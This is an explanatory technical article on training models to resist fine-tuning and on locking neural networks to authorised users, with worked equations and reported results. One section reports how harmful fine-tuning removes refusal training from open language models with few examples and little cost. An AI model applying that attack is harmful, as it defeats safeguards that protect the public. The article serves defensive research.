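# Non-fine-tunable learning and self-degrading models

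## What it means for a model to resist fine-tuning

Non-fine-tunable learning trains a machine-learning model to perform badly on a chosen kind of data, and to keep doing so after someone else trains it further on that data. A related idea, the self-degrading model, loses its general ability when someone trains it on the forbidden material. Both are meant to protect models whose weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how a model behaves) have been released. Anyone with the weights can change them, and the developer can't prevent this by suspending an account or shutting down a server, so any protection has to be in the weights.

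Researchers treat resistance to fine-tuning as a contest between a defender, who trains and releases the model, and an attacker, who holds the weights and wants an ability the defender wants to withhold. A domain is a body of data and its task, such as photographs to sort into ten classes or dangerous questions to answer. The defender wants the model to fail on the blocked domain and keep working on the permitted one. A protected model is the model after the defender applies the defence and before anyone attacks it.

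One motive for making models resist fine-tuning is commercial. Training a large model is expensive, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* that once the weights are public, other people can adapt them cheaply and capture value that would otherwise go to the trainer. The other motive is to prevent misuse. *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of classifiers repurposed to predict sensitive facts such as sexual orientation, and image generators adapted to make sexual or violent pictures.

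The motives call for somewhat different restrictions. An owner protecting intellectual property wants to block every unpaid adaptation, including uses nobody has thought of yet, while still letting paying customers adapt the model. A defender worried about misuse wants to block only harmful adaptations. This narrower block usually requires examples of the misuse to train against, which Wang and colleagues consider unrealistic because a trainer cannot foresee how others will repurpose a released model.

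### Pre-training, fine-tuning and the gradient

A neural network is a function, usually written $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for all its adjustable weights. Training uses a loss, which measures how wrong the function currently is. Classifiers commonly use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct class. If that probability is 0.9, the loss on that example is about 0.1, and if it is 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. Language models use the same loss, with the next token (a word or piece of a word) in place of the class.

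The gradient of the loss, $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$, is a list of slopes, one per weight, showing how the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. Training takes a small step the other way and repeats:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Pre-training runs this loop from random weights on a large, general dataset. Fine-tuning runs the same loop from the pre-trained weights on a smaller, more specific dataset. It works quickly because the model has already learned most of what it needs, such as edges and textures for images, or grammar and facts for text. The procedure is the same whether a hospital adapts a model to its records or a fraudster adapts it to write scams.

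Whoever fine-tunes a model also chooses which weights to update. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. Another option, which takes less compute, updates only the last layer, the part of a classifier that turns internal features into class labels. Deng and colleagues adapted an ordinary, unprotected image classifier to a new ten-class dataset. After twenty passes over the data, full fine-tuning reached about 85% accuracy. Training only a new last layer reached 44.5%, which is worse than the 62.7% that a network trained from scratch reached on the same data. A defence tested only against last-layer fine-tuning can therefore look strong even if it does nothing.

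For large models the usual economy is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. Much of a network consists of big tables of weights. LoRA leaves such a table $W_0$, of size $d \times k$, untouched and adds to it the product of two thin tables:

$$W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\; A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k},\; r \ll \min(d,k)$$

Only $A$ and $B$ change during training, and $B$ starts at zero, so the model starts out behaving exactly as released. With $d = k = 4096$ and $r = 8$, $A$ and $B$ together hold 65,536 numbers, while the full table holds almost 16.8 million. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three. Across the models they tried, the quality matched or beat full fine-tuning. The file holding the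 adaptation shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. An attacker can therefore fine-tune a model on modest hardware and easily share the result.

### Why a habit of refusing does not last

Developers already train language models to decline harmful requests, but fine-tuning can undo that training. In *Self-Destructive Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta that refuses most harmful questions, on harmful questions paired with compliant answers. At a middling learning rate, this attack raised the model's score from 5.0 to 78.5 out of 100 on a classifier that rates how harmful replies are. The model's average on four general tests of knowledge and reasoning fell only from 51.6 to 50.2.

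Fine-tuning removed the model's refusals but left nearly everything else intact. The model had gained its fluency and knowledge in pre-training, and later safety training had mostly taught it to begin its replies to harmful questions with an apology. Undoing that takes little learning, because the harmful answers draw on abilities the model never lost. The dataset does not have to be entirely harmful either. When harmful pairs made up a fifth of an otherwise harmless dataset, the harmfulness score still reached 76.6. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which ten harmful examples and less than twenty cents in fees were enough to break the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. GPT-3.5 Turbo is now an old model, but the mechanism does not depend on its age.

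One possible defence is to remove the harmful knowledge itself, which researchers call unlearning. In *CTRAP*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied two unlearning methods to Llama-2-7B and then fine-tuned the resulting models on 500 harmful examples. The models resisted at first, but after about 400 steps their losses on harmful data were close to those of a model with no defence. Yi and colleagues attribute this to the model's general adaptability, which lets an attacker teach it the removed knowledge again. Testing two methods on one model does not prove that unlearning in general has this weakness, but the result explains why a defender might target the learning process instead of particular knowledge.

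### Three goals

Deng and colleagues describe a defender's goal as three conditions. Let $f_0$ be the original model and $f_\theta$ the protected one. For any model $f$, let $L_{\text{perm}}(f)$ be its average loss on the permitted domain and $L_{\text{block}}(f)$ its average loss on the blocked one. Let $\phi$ be a fine-tuning procedure, so that $\phi(f)$ is the model $f$ after fine-tuning on blocked data.

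The protected model should first of all be as good as the original on the permitted domain, which they call intactness:

$$L_{\text{perm}}(f_\theta) \approx L_{\text{perm}}(f_0)$$

Non-transferability concerns the blocked domain before anyone touches the weights. The protected model, exactly as released, should have a far higher loss there than the original model would have after fine-tuning:

$$L_{\text{block}}(f_\theta) \gg L_{\text{block}}(\phi(f_0))$$

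Non-fine-tunability is the demanding condition. The loss should stay far higher even when the attacker fine-tunes the protected model too:

$$L_{\text{block}}(\phi(f_\theta)) \gg L_{\text{block}}(\phi(f_0))$$

The published inequality has the protected model on both sides, which must be a slip, since no quantity is much greater than itself. The original model evidently belongs on the right. If the attacker's procedure on the left does nothing, this condition becomes non-transferability, so a defence that holds against every procedure, including doing nothing, satisfies both conditions. But a defence can satisfy non-transferability without resisting fine-tuning. Non-transferable learning, a line of work from 2021 that trains classifiers to fail on other data, aims at intactness and non-transferability, and ordinary fine-tuning undoes it.

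Most of the difficulty comes from $\phi$, because the attacker picks the learning rate, the number of steps, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates), which layers to update and whether to replace some of them with random ones first. Deng and colleagues also allow that the attacker may know which defence is in place. No experiment covers every procedure, so a published result supports non-fine-tunability only for the procedures tested. There is also no agreement on how large a gap counts as $\gg$.

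Work on language models has pursued two different goals. Many users of an open language model want to fine-tune it for harmless purposes, so Wang and colleagues, in the work on self-destruction, check the protected model's accuracy after benign fine-tuning as well as its scores on release. The method in the foundation-model work of Wang and colleagues is instead meant to limit the gain from any unauthorised fine-tuning, whatever the data. "Non-fine-tunable" can therefore mean that a model resists fine-tuning on one subject or on nearly all of them, and a method that succeeds in one sense may fail in the other.

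### Two yardsticks

A model's accuracy after an attack means little unless it is compared with two other accuracies. One is the accuracy the attacker would get by fine-tuning the unprotected model. The other, called the from-scratch baseline, is the accuracy the attacker would get by training a new model on the same blocked data without using the released weights.

Suppose the blocked domain has ten equally common classes, so that guessing gives 10%, and suppose an experiment produces these invented figures.

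| Model | Permitted domain | Blocked domain |
|---|---|---|
| Original, as released | 95% | – |
| Original, after fine-tuning on blocked data | – | 85% |
| New model, trained from scratch on blocked data | – | 60% |
| Protected, as released | 94% | 10% |
| Protected, after fine-tuning on blocked data | – | 72% |

The defence lowers performance on the permitted domain by only one point, so intactness holds, and the released model is at chance on the blocked domain, so non-transferability holds too. But the attacker still reaches 72% on the blocked domain after fine-tuning, which is 13 points below what the unprotected model would have given and 12 points above training from scratch. The attacker has therefore recovered about half of the 25-point advantage that pre-training offers on this task.

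Deng and colleagues call a result in this region a partial success for the attacker. Anyone who has the blocked data can reach 60% by training from scratch, so pushing the fine-tuned model below 60% gives the defender no further protection. If the protected model reached only 12% after fine-tuning, the attacker would discard it and train from scratch instead. Anything above 60% is help from the released weights, which the defender meant to prevent.

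Both baselines depend on the test conditions. An attacker with a few hundred images might reach only 35% by training from scratch, so fine-tuning to 50% would still be a gain. Time matters too, because Deng and colleagues want fine-tuning the protected model to require at least as much overhead as training from scratch. An attacker might reach 72%, but only after ten times the training time of the 60% model. With some optimisers, SOPHON falls in the middle region if the attacker fine-tunes for long enough.

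Training from scratch is a nearly useless baseline for language models. A randomly initialised network learns almost nothing from a thousand harmful questions and answers, so almost any attack on a protected model beats this baseline. Experimenters therefore compare the protected model with the unprotected one under the same attack. An attacker who fails can realistically switch to an unprotected open model of similar ability, and no property of the defended weights can prevent that.

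### Stuck or collapsed

Papers often report that an attack "failed" and leave it there, though a fine-tuning attack can fail in two quite different ways.

The model may fail to learn. The attacker runs fine-tuning, but the loss on the blocked data hardly falls, and a ten-class classifier stays near 10% accuracy. Deng and colleagues aim for this outcome and describe the protected model as caught in a local optimum, meaning that no small change to its weights would lower the loss. The model's other abilities may or may not survive the attempt, and researchers can't tell which if they measure only the blocked domain.

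A model can also resist fine-tuning by changing a great deal and losing its general ability. Wang and colleagues build self-destructive models in which the training steps that reduce the loss on harmful data increase it on harmless data, so a model fine-tuned aggressively enough can no longer answer anything sensibly. During such fine-tuning, Yi and colleagues' model drifts towards outputting one fixed word, such as "error", whatever the input. They reason that if an attacker can use general ability to reteach what unlearning removed, harmful fine-tuning has to destroy that ability too.

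Distinguishing these outcomes requires a second measurement after the attack, on general tasks that the attack data did not cover. If the model's general scores hold while its score on the blocked task stays low, it is stuck. If the general scores fall too, it has collapsed. For language models, the harmfulness score is not enough on its own, because nonsense and a polite refusal may both score as harmless. Yi and colleagues note that nonsense can also score as harmful, because one common scoring method sometimes requires an explicit refusal before it counts a reply as safe. Wang and colleagues therefore sensibly use both scores. They call their self-destructive model compromised only when its harmfulness exceeds 10% and its general score is still above 30%, though these thresholds are arbitrary.

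A collapse sets an attacker back by only one training run, because they still have the original download and can start again with smaller steps or a different mixture of data. Collapse could also ruin a legitimate user's copy of the model if their data resembles the blocked domain, as a hospital's records on poisoning might, whereas a model that got stuck would only waste their time.

Yi and colleagues call this outcome "model collapse", a phrase that already had a better-known meaning. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) used it in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* for the degeneration that occurs when each generation of models trains on text or images produced by the previous one. Rare cases disappear first, and later models settle on a narrow range of outputs that bears little resemblance to the original data. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues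 (2025) reviewed 28 papers on this kind of collapse, found eight definitions, some of them in conflict, and argued that several of the prominent disaster scenarios are easy to avoid. Collapse from synthetic data is unintended and builds up over a succession of models, whereas the collapse in *CTRAP* happens to a single model during a single fine-tuning run, because the defender arranged for it beforehand.

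## Locking a network so that only authorised users can run it, from 2019

Resistance to fine-tuning grew out of the easier problem of making a stolen network useless to the thief. Owners had mostly relied on watermarks, hidden marks they train into a network and can later show as proof of ownership. A watermarked network still works just as well for the thief, so the owner has to discover the theft and then pursue it. Model locking instead changes the network so that it works properly only with a secret key, a special input or a trusted device.

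A locked network should perform its original task only for key holders. Attackers usually want it for that same task, and many will have some suitable training data, so they can try to repair the network by fine-tuning it. How well a lock withstands fine-tuning depends on what the secret is and how much of the network it affects.

### Passport layers

Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *[Extended version] Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification* found that a forger could add a counterfeit watermark to a finished network in under two minutes, without its training data, after which two people could claim to own it. To prevent this, they made the network's accuracy depend on a secret, which they call a passport.

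A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, known as filters, across an image, and each filter produces one output channel. Many networks then multiply each channel by a scale $\gamma$ and add a shift $\beta$. These are normally learned numbers that anyone with the weights can read. Fan and colleagues calculate them from passports instead:

$$O = \gamma\,(W * X) + \beta, \qquad \gamma = \mathrm{Avg}(W * P_\gamma), \qquad \beta = \mathrm{Avg}(W * P_\beta)$$

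Here $X$ is the layer's input, $W$ its filters, $*$ the convolution, and $\mathrm{Avg}$ an average that reduces each channel to one number. The passports $P_\gamma$ and $P_\beta$ are arrays that pass through the same filters as a real input. Fan and colleagues made theirs by running chosen images through a trained network and recording what reached each layer. Because the passports are present throughout training, the filters end up working only with those scales and shifts.

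A layer with two filters and an input of two numbers shows the effect. The filters are $(1, 2)$ and $(2, -1)$, the shifts are zero, and the predicted class is the one whose channel has the larger output. For the input $(2, 1)$, which belongs to class 1, the filters give $1\cdot2 + 2\cdot1 = 4$ and $2\cdot2 - 1\cdot1 = 3$. The scales come from applying the same filters to the passport.

| Passport | Scales | Final outputs | Predicted class |
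|---|---|---|---|
| Secret one, $(1, 1)$ | 3 and 1 | 12 and 3 | 1, correct |
| Guessed one, $(1, -1)$ | −1 and 3 | −4 and 9 | 2, wrong |

The weights are identical in both rows, so a thief who copies them perfectly still gets the wrong answer.

Legitimate users receive the passport with the network and supply it each time they run the network, which adds about 10% to the running time. With random passports, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, which is about 10% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and about 1% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Fan and colleagues also describe two schemes in which the owner keeps the passport and distributes a network that runs without one. These schemes help to prove ownership but don't prevent anyone from using the network.

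A thief with the original training data can do much better by leaving the filters alone and searching for working scales and shifts. In AlexNet, one of the two classifiers tested, the passport layers have 896 channels in total, so the thief has only 1,792 scales and shifts to find. On CIFAR-10, the search reached at most 84% accuracy with AlexNet, compared with about 91% with the real passports, and at most 70% with ResNet-18, the other classifier, compared with about 95%. AlexNet's seven-point loss would deter few thieves, and later researchers built stronger attacks on passports.

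Fan and colleagues fine-tuned passport networks on new datasets to test whether the owner's signature, encoded in the plus and minus signs of the scales, was still readable. It was in nearly every case. This is good evidence that the signature is useful in ownership disputes, but it doesn't show whether fine-tuning can unlock a network for unauthorised users.

### Encrypted weights and keyed chips

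A passport network's filters are still readable to anyone who copies the file. Alam, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Deep-Lock*, encrypt every weight. From one master key they derive a separate key $k_i$ for each weight $w_i$. They write the weight in binary, flip its bits wherever the key has a 1 (the operation $\oplus$), and pass the result through an S-box, a fixed table that swaps each pattern of bits for another:

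$$w'_i = S(w_i \oplus k_i), \qquad w_i = S^{-1}(w'_i) \oplus k_i$$

The equation on the left locks the network and the one on the right unlocks it. Alam and colleagues took the table and the key-derivation procedure from AES, a widely used encryption standard, so only the master key has to stay secret. On a device, the key is stored in a trusted platform module, a chip designed to keep keys unreadable. For a cloud service, the owner can give customers the key and access to the locked model. The software decrypts the weights again for every query, which is meant to avoid leaving an unlocked copy in memory.

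The right key restored the original accuracy, while a hundred random wrong keys gave chance accuracy on average. Alam and colleagues then gave an attacker 10% of the training data, but fine-tuning the locked network never raised its accuracy above chance on any of three ten-class datasets.

This is weaker than it sounds, because the attacker could still train a network from scratch. A tenth of MNIST, one of the three datasets, is 6,000 labelled images of handwritten digits, and a small network can learn a lot from those.

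The scheme is weaker against authorised users, because a cloud customer who holds the master key can run the unlocking procedure once, save the decrypted weights and pass them on. On a device, the customer never sees the key, so security depends on the hardware.

Earlier in 2020, Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava had tied the key to the hardware more closely. *NNSplitter* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2020 scheme as a modified form of backpropagation, the standard procedure for calculating gradients, that uses the key throughout training. The chip that runs the network contains the same key, and the network loses much of its accuracy if its weights are copied to another device. The scheme requires modified hardware and can't protect a network that is already trained.

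Fine-tuning also works quite well against this kind of lock. According to figures that Alam and colleagues cite, an attacker with 10% of the training data got a locked network to 82.43% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and 78.53% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% for random guessing on either dataset.

*Older and Wiser* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that does not require redesigning the chip. Circuits change slightly as they age. The method ages them at random to produce authorised chips, and also fine-tunes the network. The networks' accuracy stayed nearly the same on authorised chips and fell to about 10% on others.

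### NNSplitter: a few hundred false weights

Many phones have a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of the processor and memory that ordinary software cannot read. Storing a whole network there would protect it, but many networks are too large. Zhou and colleagues put the secure memory available to applications at about 10 megabytes. NNSplitter therefore leaves nearly all of the network in ordinary memory, replaces a few weights with false ones and keeps the information needed to correct them in the secure area.

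The defence is designed against a thief who downloads a phone app, takes it apart and extracts the model file, which contains the false weights. An optimiser chooses these by looking for changes that raise the network's loss as much as possible, with a penalty for each weight changed. It can change only weights very close to a constant $c$. Replacing each true value with $c$ barely affects accuracy, so the secure memory needs to hold only $c$ and a list of positions. A second network learns by trial and error which filters to alter, with a higher reward the further accuracy falls. The false values must stay within the range of the original weights so that a thief can't spot them by their size.

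On CIFAR-10, Zhou and colleagues altered 275 of the 11.17 million weights in a ResNet-18, and accuracy fell from 93.07% to 10%. Altering the same number of randomly chosen weights left accuracy at 91.35%. For authorised users, the secure area corrects the affected channels at each layer, which restored accuracy to 93.07%.

Zhou and colleagues then tried to repair the locked networks using between 1% and 10% of the training data. With 10%, a VGG-11 classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 10.78% to 48.75%, still far below its original 92.39%. Accuracy also stayed below 50% when they clipped unusually large weights. The result depended on spreading the changes through the network. Altering only the first layer reduced accuracy just as sharply, but fine-tuning restored it. Altering only the last layer lowered accuracy by less than two points in the first place.

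Only 876 of the network's 28 million weights are false, yet they can be very hard to repair by fine-tuning. An attacker who knew the method and could locate the false weights would not need to relearn them from data, because the true values are all close to one constant. The list of positions acts as a secret mask over the network, an idea that reappears in private-mask pre-training.

### ModelLock: a key in the input

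An owner can also lock a network without special hardware by requiring users to alter their inputs. *Automatically Lock Your Neural Networks When You're Away* (2021) describes a simple version. The owner splits the training data in half, adds a secret pattern to one half while keeping its labels correct, and gives the other half wrong labels. The trained network classifies an input properly only when it carries the pattern.

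Gao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ModelLock*, replace the pattern with a change of artistic style. They consider an owner who fine-tunes a public model on private data, perhaps through a cloud provider that might leak the result. Before training, the owner edits 95% of the images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, following a text instruction such as "with oil pastel". If $G$ is the image editor and $m$ sets the strength of the edit, each image $x$ becomes

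$$x' = (1 - m)\,x + m\,G(x, \text{prompt})$$

The edited images keep their correct labels. The remaining 5% stay unedited and get a wrong label, which in classification is an extra, meaningless class. Ordinary fine-tuning on this mixture teaches the network to recognise oil pastels of cats but mislabel photographs of cats.

The secret consists of the prompt, the diffusion model and the editing settings. None of them is stored in the network or needs a secure chip, but the user must keep all three and edit every image before classifying it. Across six classification datasets, locking cut average accuracy on unedited images from 93.94% to 5.72%.

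That fall in accuracy shows that the network gives wrong labels, but not that it has lost the ability to recognise the objects. A thief could delete the meaningless class and take the next most likely answer. How well this works presumably depends on how much the edited images differ from ordinary photographs, and Gao and colleagues want them to be very different. They argue that fine-tuning cannot easily restore the network because the thief lacks the private data and the network learned from a very different distribution. They also report that their adaptive attacks did not easily unlock the model unless the attacker knew both the prompt and the diffusion model. But the argument about fine-tuning depends on the thief lacking suitable data, so it offers little reassurance to an owner whose task has a good public dataset.

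Locks of this kind remain uncommon, and *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026), a survey, describes the family as small compared with watermarking. It lists two relatives of ModelLock: FMLock, whose key is a fixed noise pattern, and PCDiff, which applies locking to diffusion models.

### ProDiF: locking the features that transfer

Locking a network's original task can do little to stop a thief who wants to use it for a different one. Zhou, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ProDiF* on NNSplitter, a locking method with the same lead author. They locked networks trained on one set of digits, then fine-tuned them on a small sample from another set. The locked networks did almost as well as unprotected ones. NNSplitter had made the networks' answers wrong but left intact most of the features, such as edge detectors, that make a trained network worth adapting.

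ProDiF therefore targets the filters that transfer best. The defender doesn't know what data the thief will use, so Zhou and colleagues generate variations on the original data and measure how consistently each filter responds across them. In each convolutional layer, except those with the smallest filters, they select the most consistent filter and change its weights. To choose the changes, they simulate a thief who fine-tunes the network on the generated data, then adjust the selected filters so that the network performs badly even after fine-tuning. Alternating between attack and defence on the same network achieved almost nothing, because the attacker acts last.

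The altered network sits in ordinary memory, and the trusted execution environment holds the differences between the altered weights and the true ones. These differences take up 79 to 133 kilobytes in the networks tested. For an authorised user, the environment applies the differences to the same input and subtracts the result from the altered output. In the small layer used earlier, suppose the public file contains $(1, -3)$ in place of the true filter $(1, 2)$. On the input $(2, 1)$, the altered filter gives −1 instead of 4. The stored difference, $(0, -5)$, gives −5 on that input, and $-1 - (-5) = 4$. The correction is exact, so authorised users lose no accuracy.

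A thief who runs the altered network on its original task without fine-tuning gets between 8% and 13% accuracy on all six datasets tested. For example, the accuracy of an MNIST classifier falls from 99.03% to 10.04%.

The paper's headline figure for transfer is a 74.65% reduction in average accuracy. Zhou and colleagues used three sets of digits, MNIST, USPS (from envelopes) and SVHN (from photographs of house numbers). They trained a network on each set, fine-tuned it on 5% of the training data from each of the others, and averaged the accuracy over the six possible pairs.

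| Attacker's starting point | MNIST to SVHN | SVHN to MNIST | Average of six pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected network | 81.5% | 94.8% | 89.9% |
| NNSplitter | 80.5% | 94.3% | 89.5% |
| ProDiF | 19.6% | 10.1% | 15.3% |
| New network, trained from scratch | 68.4% | 79.2% | 76.8% |

The 74.65 figure is the gap, in percentage points, between the unprotected and ProDiF averages. This is a drop of about 83% relative to the unprotected accuracy.

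The thief could reach 76.8% by training a network from scratch, so they lose only about 13 points, which is the entire gain from stealing an unprotected network.

ProDiF's low figures might not survive a more patient attack. The simulated attacker stopped once accuracy had failed to improve for three validation rounds, but a network designed to get stuck would be expected to stall early on. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their comparison of fine-tuning ranges covers only one optimiser, although they conclude that ProDiF is effective "regardless of how attackers fine-tune the protected model". Accuracy also depended somewhat on the choice of layers. In the transfer from MNIST to USPS, fine-tuning the whole network gave 17.9%, while fine-tuning only the last layer gave 22.3%. When the defence altered only the first layer, those figures rose to 39.4% and 58.1%.

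### What an authorised user can still do

All these methods let only people with the key use the network, but those people can use it on any input. *MAP MAsk Pruning for Source Free Model Intellectual Property Protection* (2024) criticises earlier protections for this, noting that authorised users can easily transfer a good model to similar tasks the owner never agreed to.

The passport experiments suggest that a lock interferes little with fine-tuning a network for a new task. After fine-tuning from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, the passport version of AlexNet reached 64.6%, against 65.5% for the ordinary version. ProDiF's resistance to transfer applies only to the altered copy in ordinary memory. An authorised user runs the corrected network, whose features do transfer. The secure hardware stops them reading the true filters, but it doesn't check what images they submit. A company that licensed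 a face recogniser to unlock its own staff's phones could therefore run it on footage of a crowd.

Preventing that requires applicability authorization, which restricts the data a model works on, whoever is running it.

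## Non-transferable learning, 2021: a classifier trained to fail on other data

*Non-Transferable Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) built this kind of restriction into the weights. Non-transferable learning, or NTL, trains a classifier on two sets of labelled images at once, to give right answers on the permitted domain and wrong answers on the blocked one. The two domains have the same classes but look different, like handwritten digits and photographed house numbers. Everyone who downloads the network gets the same weights and the same restriction, so there is no key to leak.

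An ordinary network trained on USPS, a dataset of digits from envelopes, correctly classifies 84.7% of MNIST digits without having trained on any of them. Most research on transfer, including domain adaptation and domain generalisation, aims to raise such figures, whereas NTL is meant to lower them to the level of guessing while preserving accuracy on the permitted domain.

The main version, target-specified NTL, needs labelled examples from the blocked domain. Wang and colleagues also developed a source-only version, which generates substitute images for owners who have no such examples.

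### Features that depend on the domain

The classifier has a feature extractor, $\Phi$, which turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $z$, its features, and a small head, which turns the features into a label $y$. The extractors in these experiments were standard image networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the head had three new layers.

To decide what the features should be like, Wang and colleagues started from information bottleneck theory, which uses mutual information. The mutual information between features and label, $I(z;y)$, is the number of bits by which knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the label. It is zero if the features don't help predict the class, and $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, if they determine which of ten equally common classes is correct. According to the theory, good features keep everything relevant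 to the label and as little else about the image as possible. They should also be independent of any nuisance, meaning something that changes the image without changing its label.

The domain is a nuisance in this sense, since a seven has the same label whether it appears on an envelope or a front door. Let $n$ be 0 for a permitted image and 1 for a blocked one. The information bottleneck calls for $I(z;n) = 0$, so that the head can treat both domains alike. NTL does the opposite and tries to make $I(z;n)$ large. With equal numbers of images from each domain, its maximum is one bit, at which point an image's domain can always be determined from its features. The head can then classify accurately in one domain and poorly in the other.

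Proposition 1 of the paper sets a ceiling on this quantity:

$$I(z;n) \le I(z;x) - I(z;y\mid n)$$

The features can contain at most as much information about the domain as they contain about the image, minus the information they contain about the label once the domain is known. This holds because the extractor's only input is the image, so its features can't contain more information about the label and the domain together than about the image.

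Suppose the features carry 4 bits about the image and 3.3 bits about the label in both domains. They can then carry at most 0.7 bits about the domain. If they lost all their label information on blocked images, the average label information across the two domains would fall to about 1.7 bits and the limit on domain information would rise to 2.3. That limit would have no effect, because domain information can't exceed one bit. Making blocked images harder to classify therefore lets the features carry more information about the domain.

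But raising the ceiling doesn't put any domain information into the features. Wang and colleagues therefore offer two theorems about things that training can change directly: raising the classification loss reduces $I(z;y)$, and pushing the two domains' features apart increases $I(z;n)$. They also checked $I(z;n)$ on MNIST by training separate networks to guess the domain from the features, and found that it rose during NTL training.

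The theorem about the loss isn't true in general. A counterexample is a network that labels every 0 as 1, every 1 as 2, and so on, with every 9 labeled as 0. It satisfies the theorem's assumptions that the true and predicted classes are evenly balanced. Its accuracy is zero and its loss can be enormous, but anyone who knows the pattern can reverse it and recover every label, so the features have lost no label information. The loss on the blocked domain can therefore be high while the features still distinguish its classes perfectly, and an attacker who can retrain the head could use them.

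### The objective, step by step

The simplest way to train such a network is to subtract one loss from another:

$$\mathcal{L} = L_{\text{perm}} - \min(\beta,\ \alpha L_{\text{block}})$$

Training lowers $\mathcal{L}$, which lowers the loss on the permitted domain, $L_{\text{perm}}$ (the retain term), and raises the loss on the blocked domain through the part after the minus sign (the suppression term). Wang and colleagues set the scaling factor $\alpha$ to 0.1 and the cap $\beta$ to 1. One version of the paper prints a maximum instead of the minimum, which must be an error because the text describes $\beta$ as an upper bound.

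The cap is needed because a classification loss has no upper limit. A network that assigns equal probability to ten classes has a loss of about 2.3, but a confidently wrong one can have a loss of 50 or 500. Without a cap, raising the blocked loss from 50 to 500 would lower the objective by 45, while dropping from perfect accuracy to uniform guessing on the permitted domain would raise it by only 2.3. Training could therefore sacrifice accuracy on the permitted domain to make blocked answers more wrong. With the cap, the suppression term stops growing once the blocked loss reaches 10. Its gradient is then zero, so only the permitted loss still affects the weights.

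Training can also satisfy this objective by changing little besides the head, which is another weakness. The extractor could keep producing the same useful features for both domains while the head learned to recognise blocked images and mislabel them. An attacker with a few labelled blocked images could then repair the network by retraining the head. To make training change the extractor too, Wang and colleagues added a measure of how far apart the two domains' features are.

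The measure is maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which compares two sets of points by averaging the similarity between pairs. The similarity of two feature lists $a$ and $b$ is $k(a,b) = e^{-\lVert a-b\rVert^2}$, which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. For permitted features $p, p'$ and blocked features $q, q'$,

$$\text{MMD} = \mathrm{avg}\,k(p,p') + \mathrm{avg}\,k(q,q') - 2\,\mathrm{avg}\,k(p,q)$$

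Statisticians usually call this quantity the squared MMD. If the average similarity is 0.7 between permitted images, 0.6 between blocked images and 0.05 across the two domains, the MMD is $0.7 + 0.6 - 0.1 = 1.2$. If the extractor mixes the domains so that all three averages are 0.65, the MMD is zero. Wang and colleagues used five versions of $k$ with different widths, scaled to the data. With a single badly chosen width, every pair could look equally dissimilar, and training would have no useful gradient.

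The full objective multiplies the blocked loss by this distance, which has its own scaling factor and cap:

$$\mathcal{L} = L_{\text{perm}} - \min(\beta,\ \alpha\, L_{\text{block}}\, D), \qquad D = \min(\beta',\ \alpha'\,\text{MMD})$$

Again $\alpha' = 0.1$ and $\beta' = 1$. Suppose that at some step the permitted loss is 0.2, the blocked loss is 5 and the MMD is 1.2. Then $D = \min(1,\ 0.12) = 0.12$, and

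$$\mathcal{L} = 0.2 - \min(1,\ 0.1 \times 5 \times 0.12) = 0.2 - 0.06 = 0.14$$

Doubling the blocked loss to 10 would lower the total to 0.08. If the MMD were zero, though, raising the blocked loss would not lower the total at all. Scrambling labels in the head therefore no longer helps unless the extractor also separates the domains.

The caps have little effect at these settings. With an MMD of 1.2, the blocked loss would have to exceed 83 before the outer cap took effect. Wang and colleagues report that the distance never reached its own cap in their experiments. With a single version of $k$, it couldn't have, because the MMD is then at most 2 and $D$ is at most 0.2.

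Separating the domains can leave the information an attacker wants intact. The MMD rises if each domain's features bunch together, which would tend to mix up the blocked classes, but it also rises if the two sets of features move apart. An extractor could add a large constant to one feature of every blocked image. This would remove nearly all similarity between the domains while leaving the blocked classes as distinct as before, so a new head could learn to tell them apart. The objective doesn't simulate an attacker who retrains the network, and SOPHON's tests later confirmed that ordinary fine-tuning on blocked data undoes NTL.

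### Accuracy before and after

Wang and colleagues tested every pairing of five digit datasets. Three of them, MNIST, USPS and SVHN, also appear in the ProDiF experiments. The other two are MNIST-M, which places MNIST digits on varied backgrounds, and SYN-D, which has synthetic digits on noisy backgrounds. Each network was trained on 8,000 images from each domain, and the accuracies are averages over three runs.

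The experiments also used VisDA, a twelve-class dataset in which the permitted images are computer renderings of objects and the blocked ones are photographs. In the table, the blocked figure for each digit network is its average over the other four datasets. "Before" means an ordinary network trained only on the permitted domain.

| Permitted domain | Permitted, before | Permitted, after | Blocked, before | Blocked, after |
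|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.9% | 97.9% | 53.2% | 11.6% |
| USPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 45.1% | 9.0% |
| SVHN | 89.5% | 88.4% | 52.7% | 11.4% |
| MNIST-M | 91.3% | 89.2% | 67.6% | 13.7% |
| SYN-D | 97.2% | 96.1% | 52.0% | 9.6% |
| VisDA renderings | 93.4% | 92.8% | 45.2% | 8.9% |

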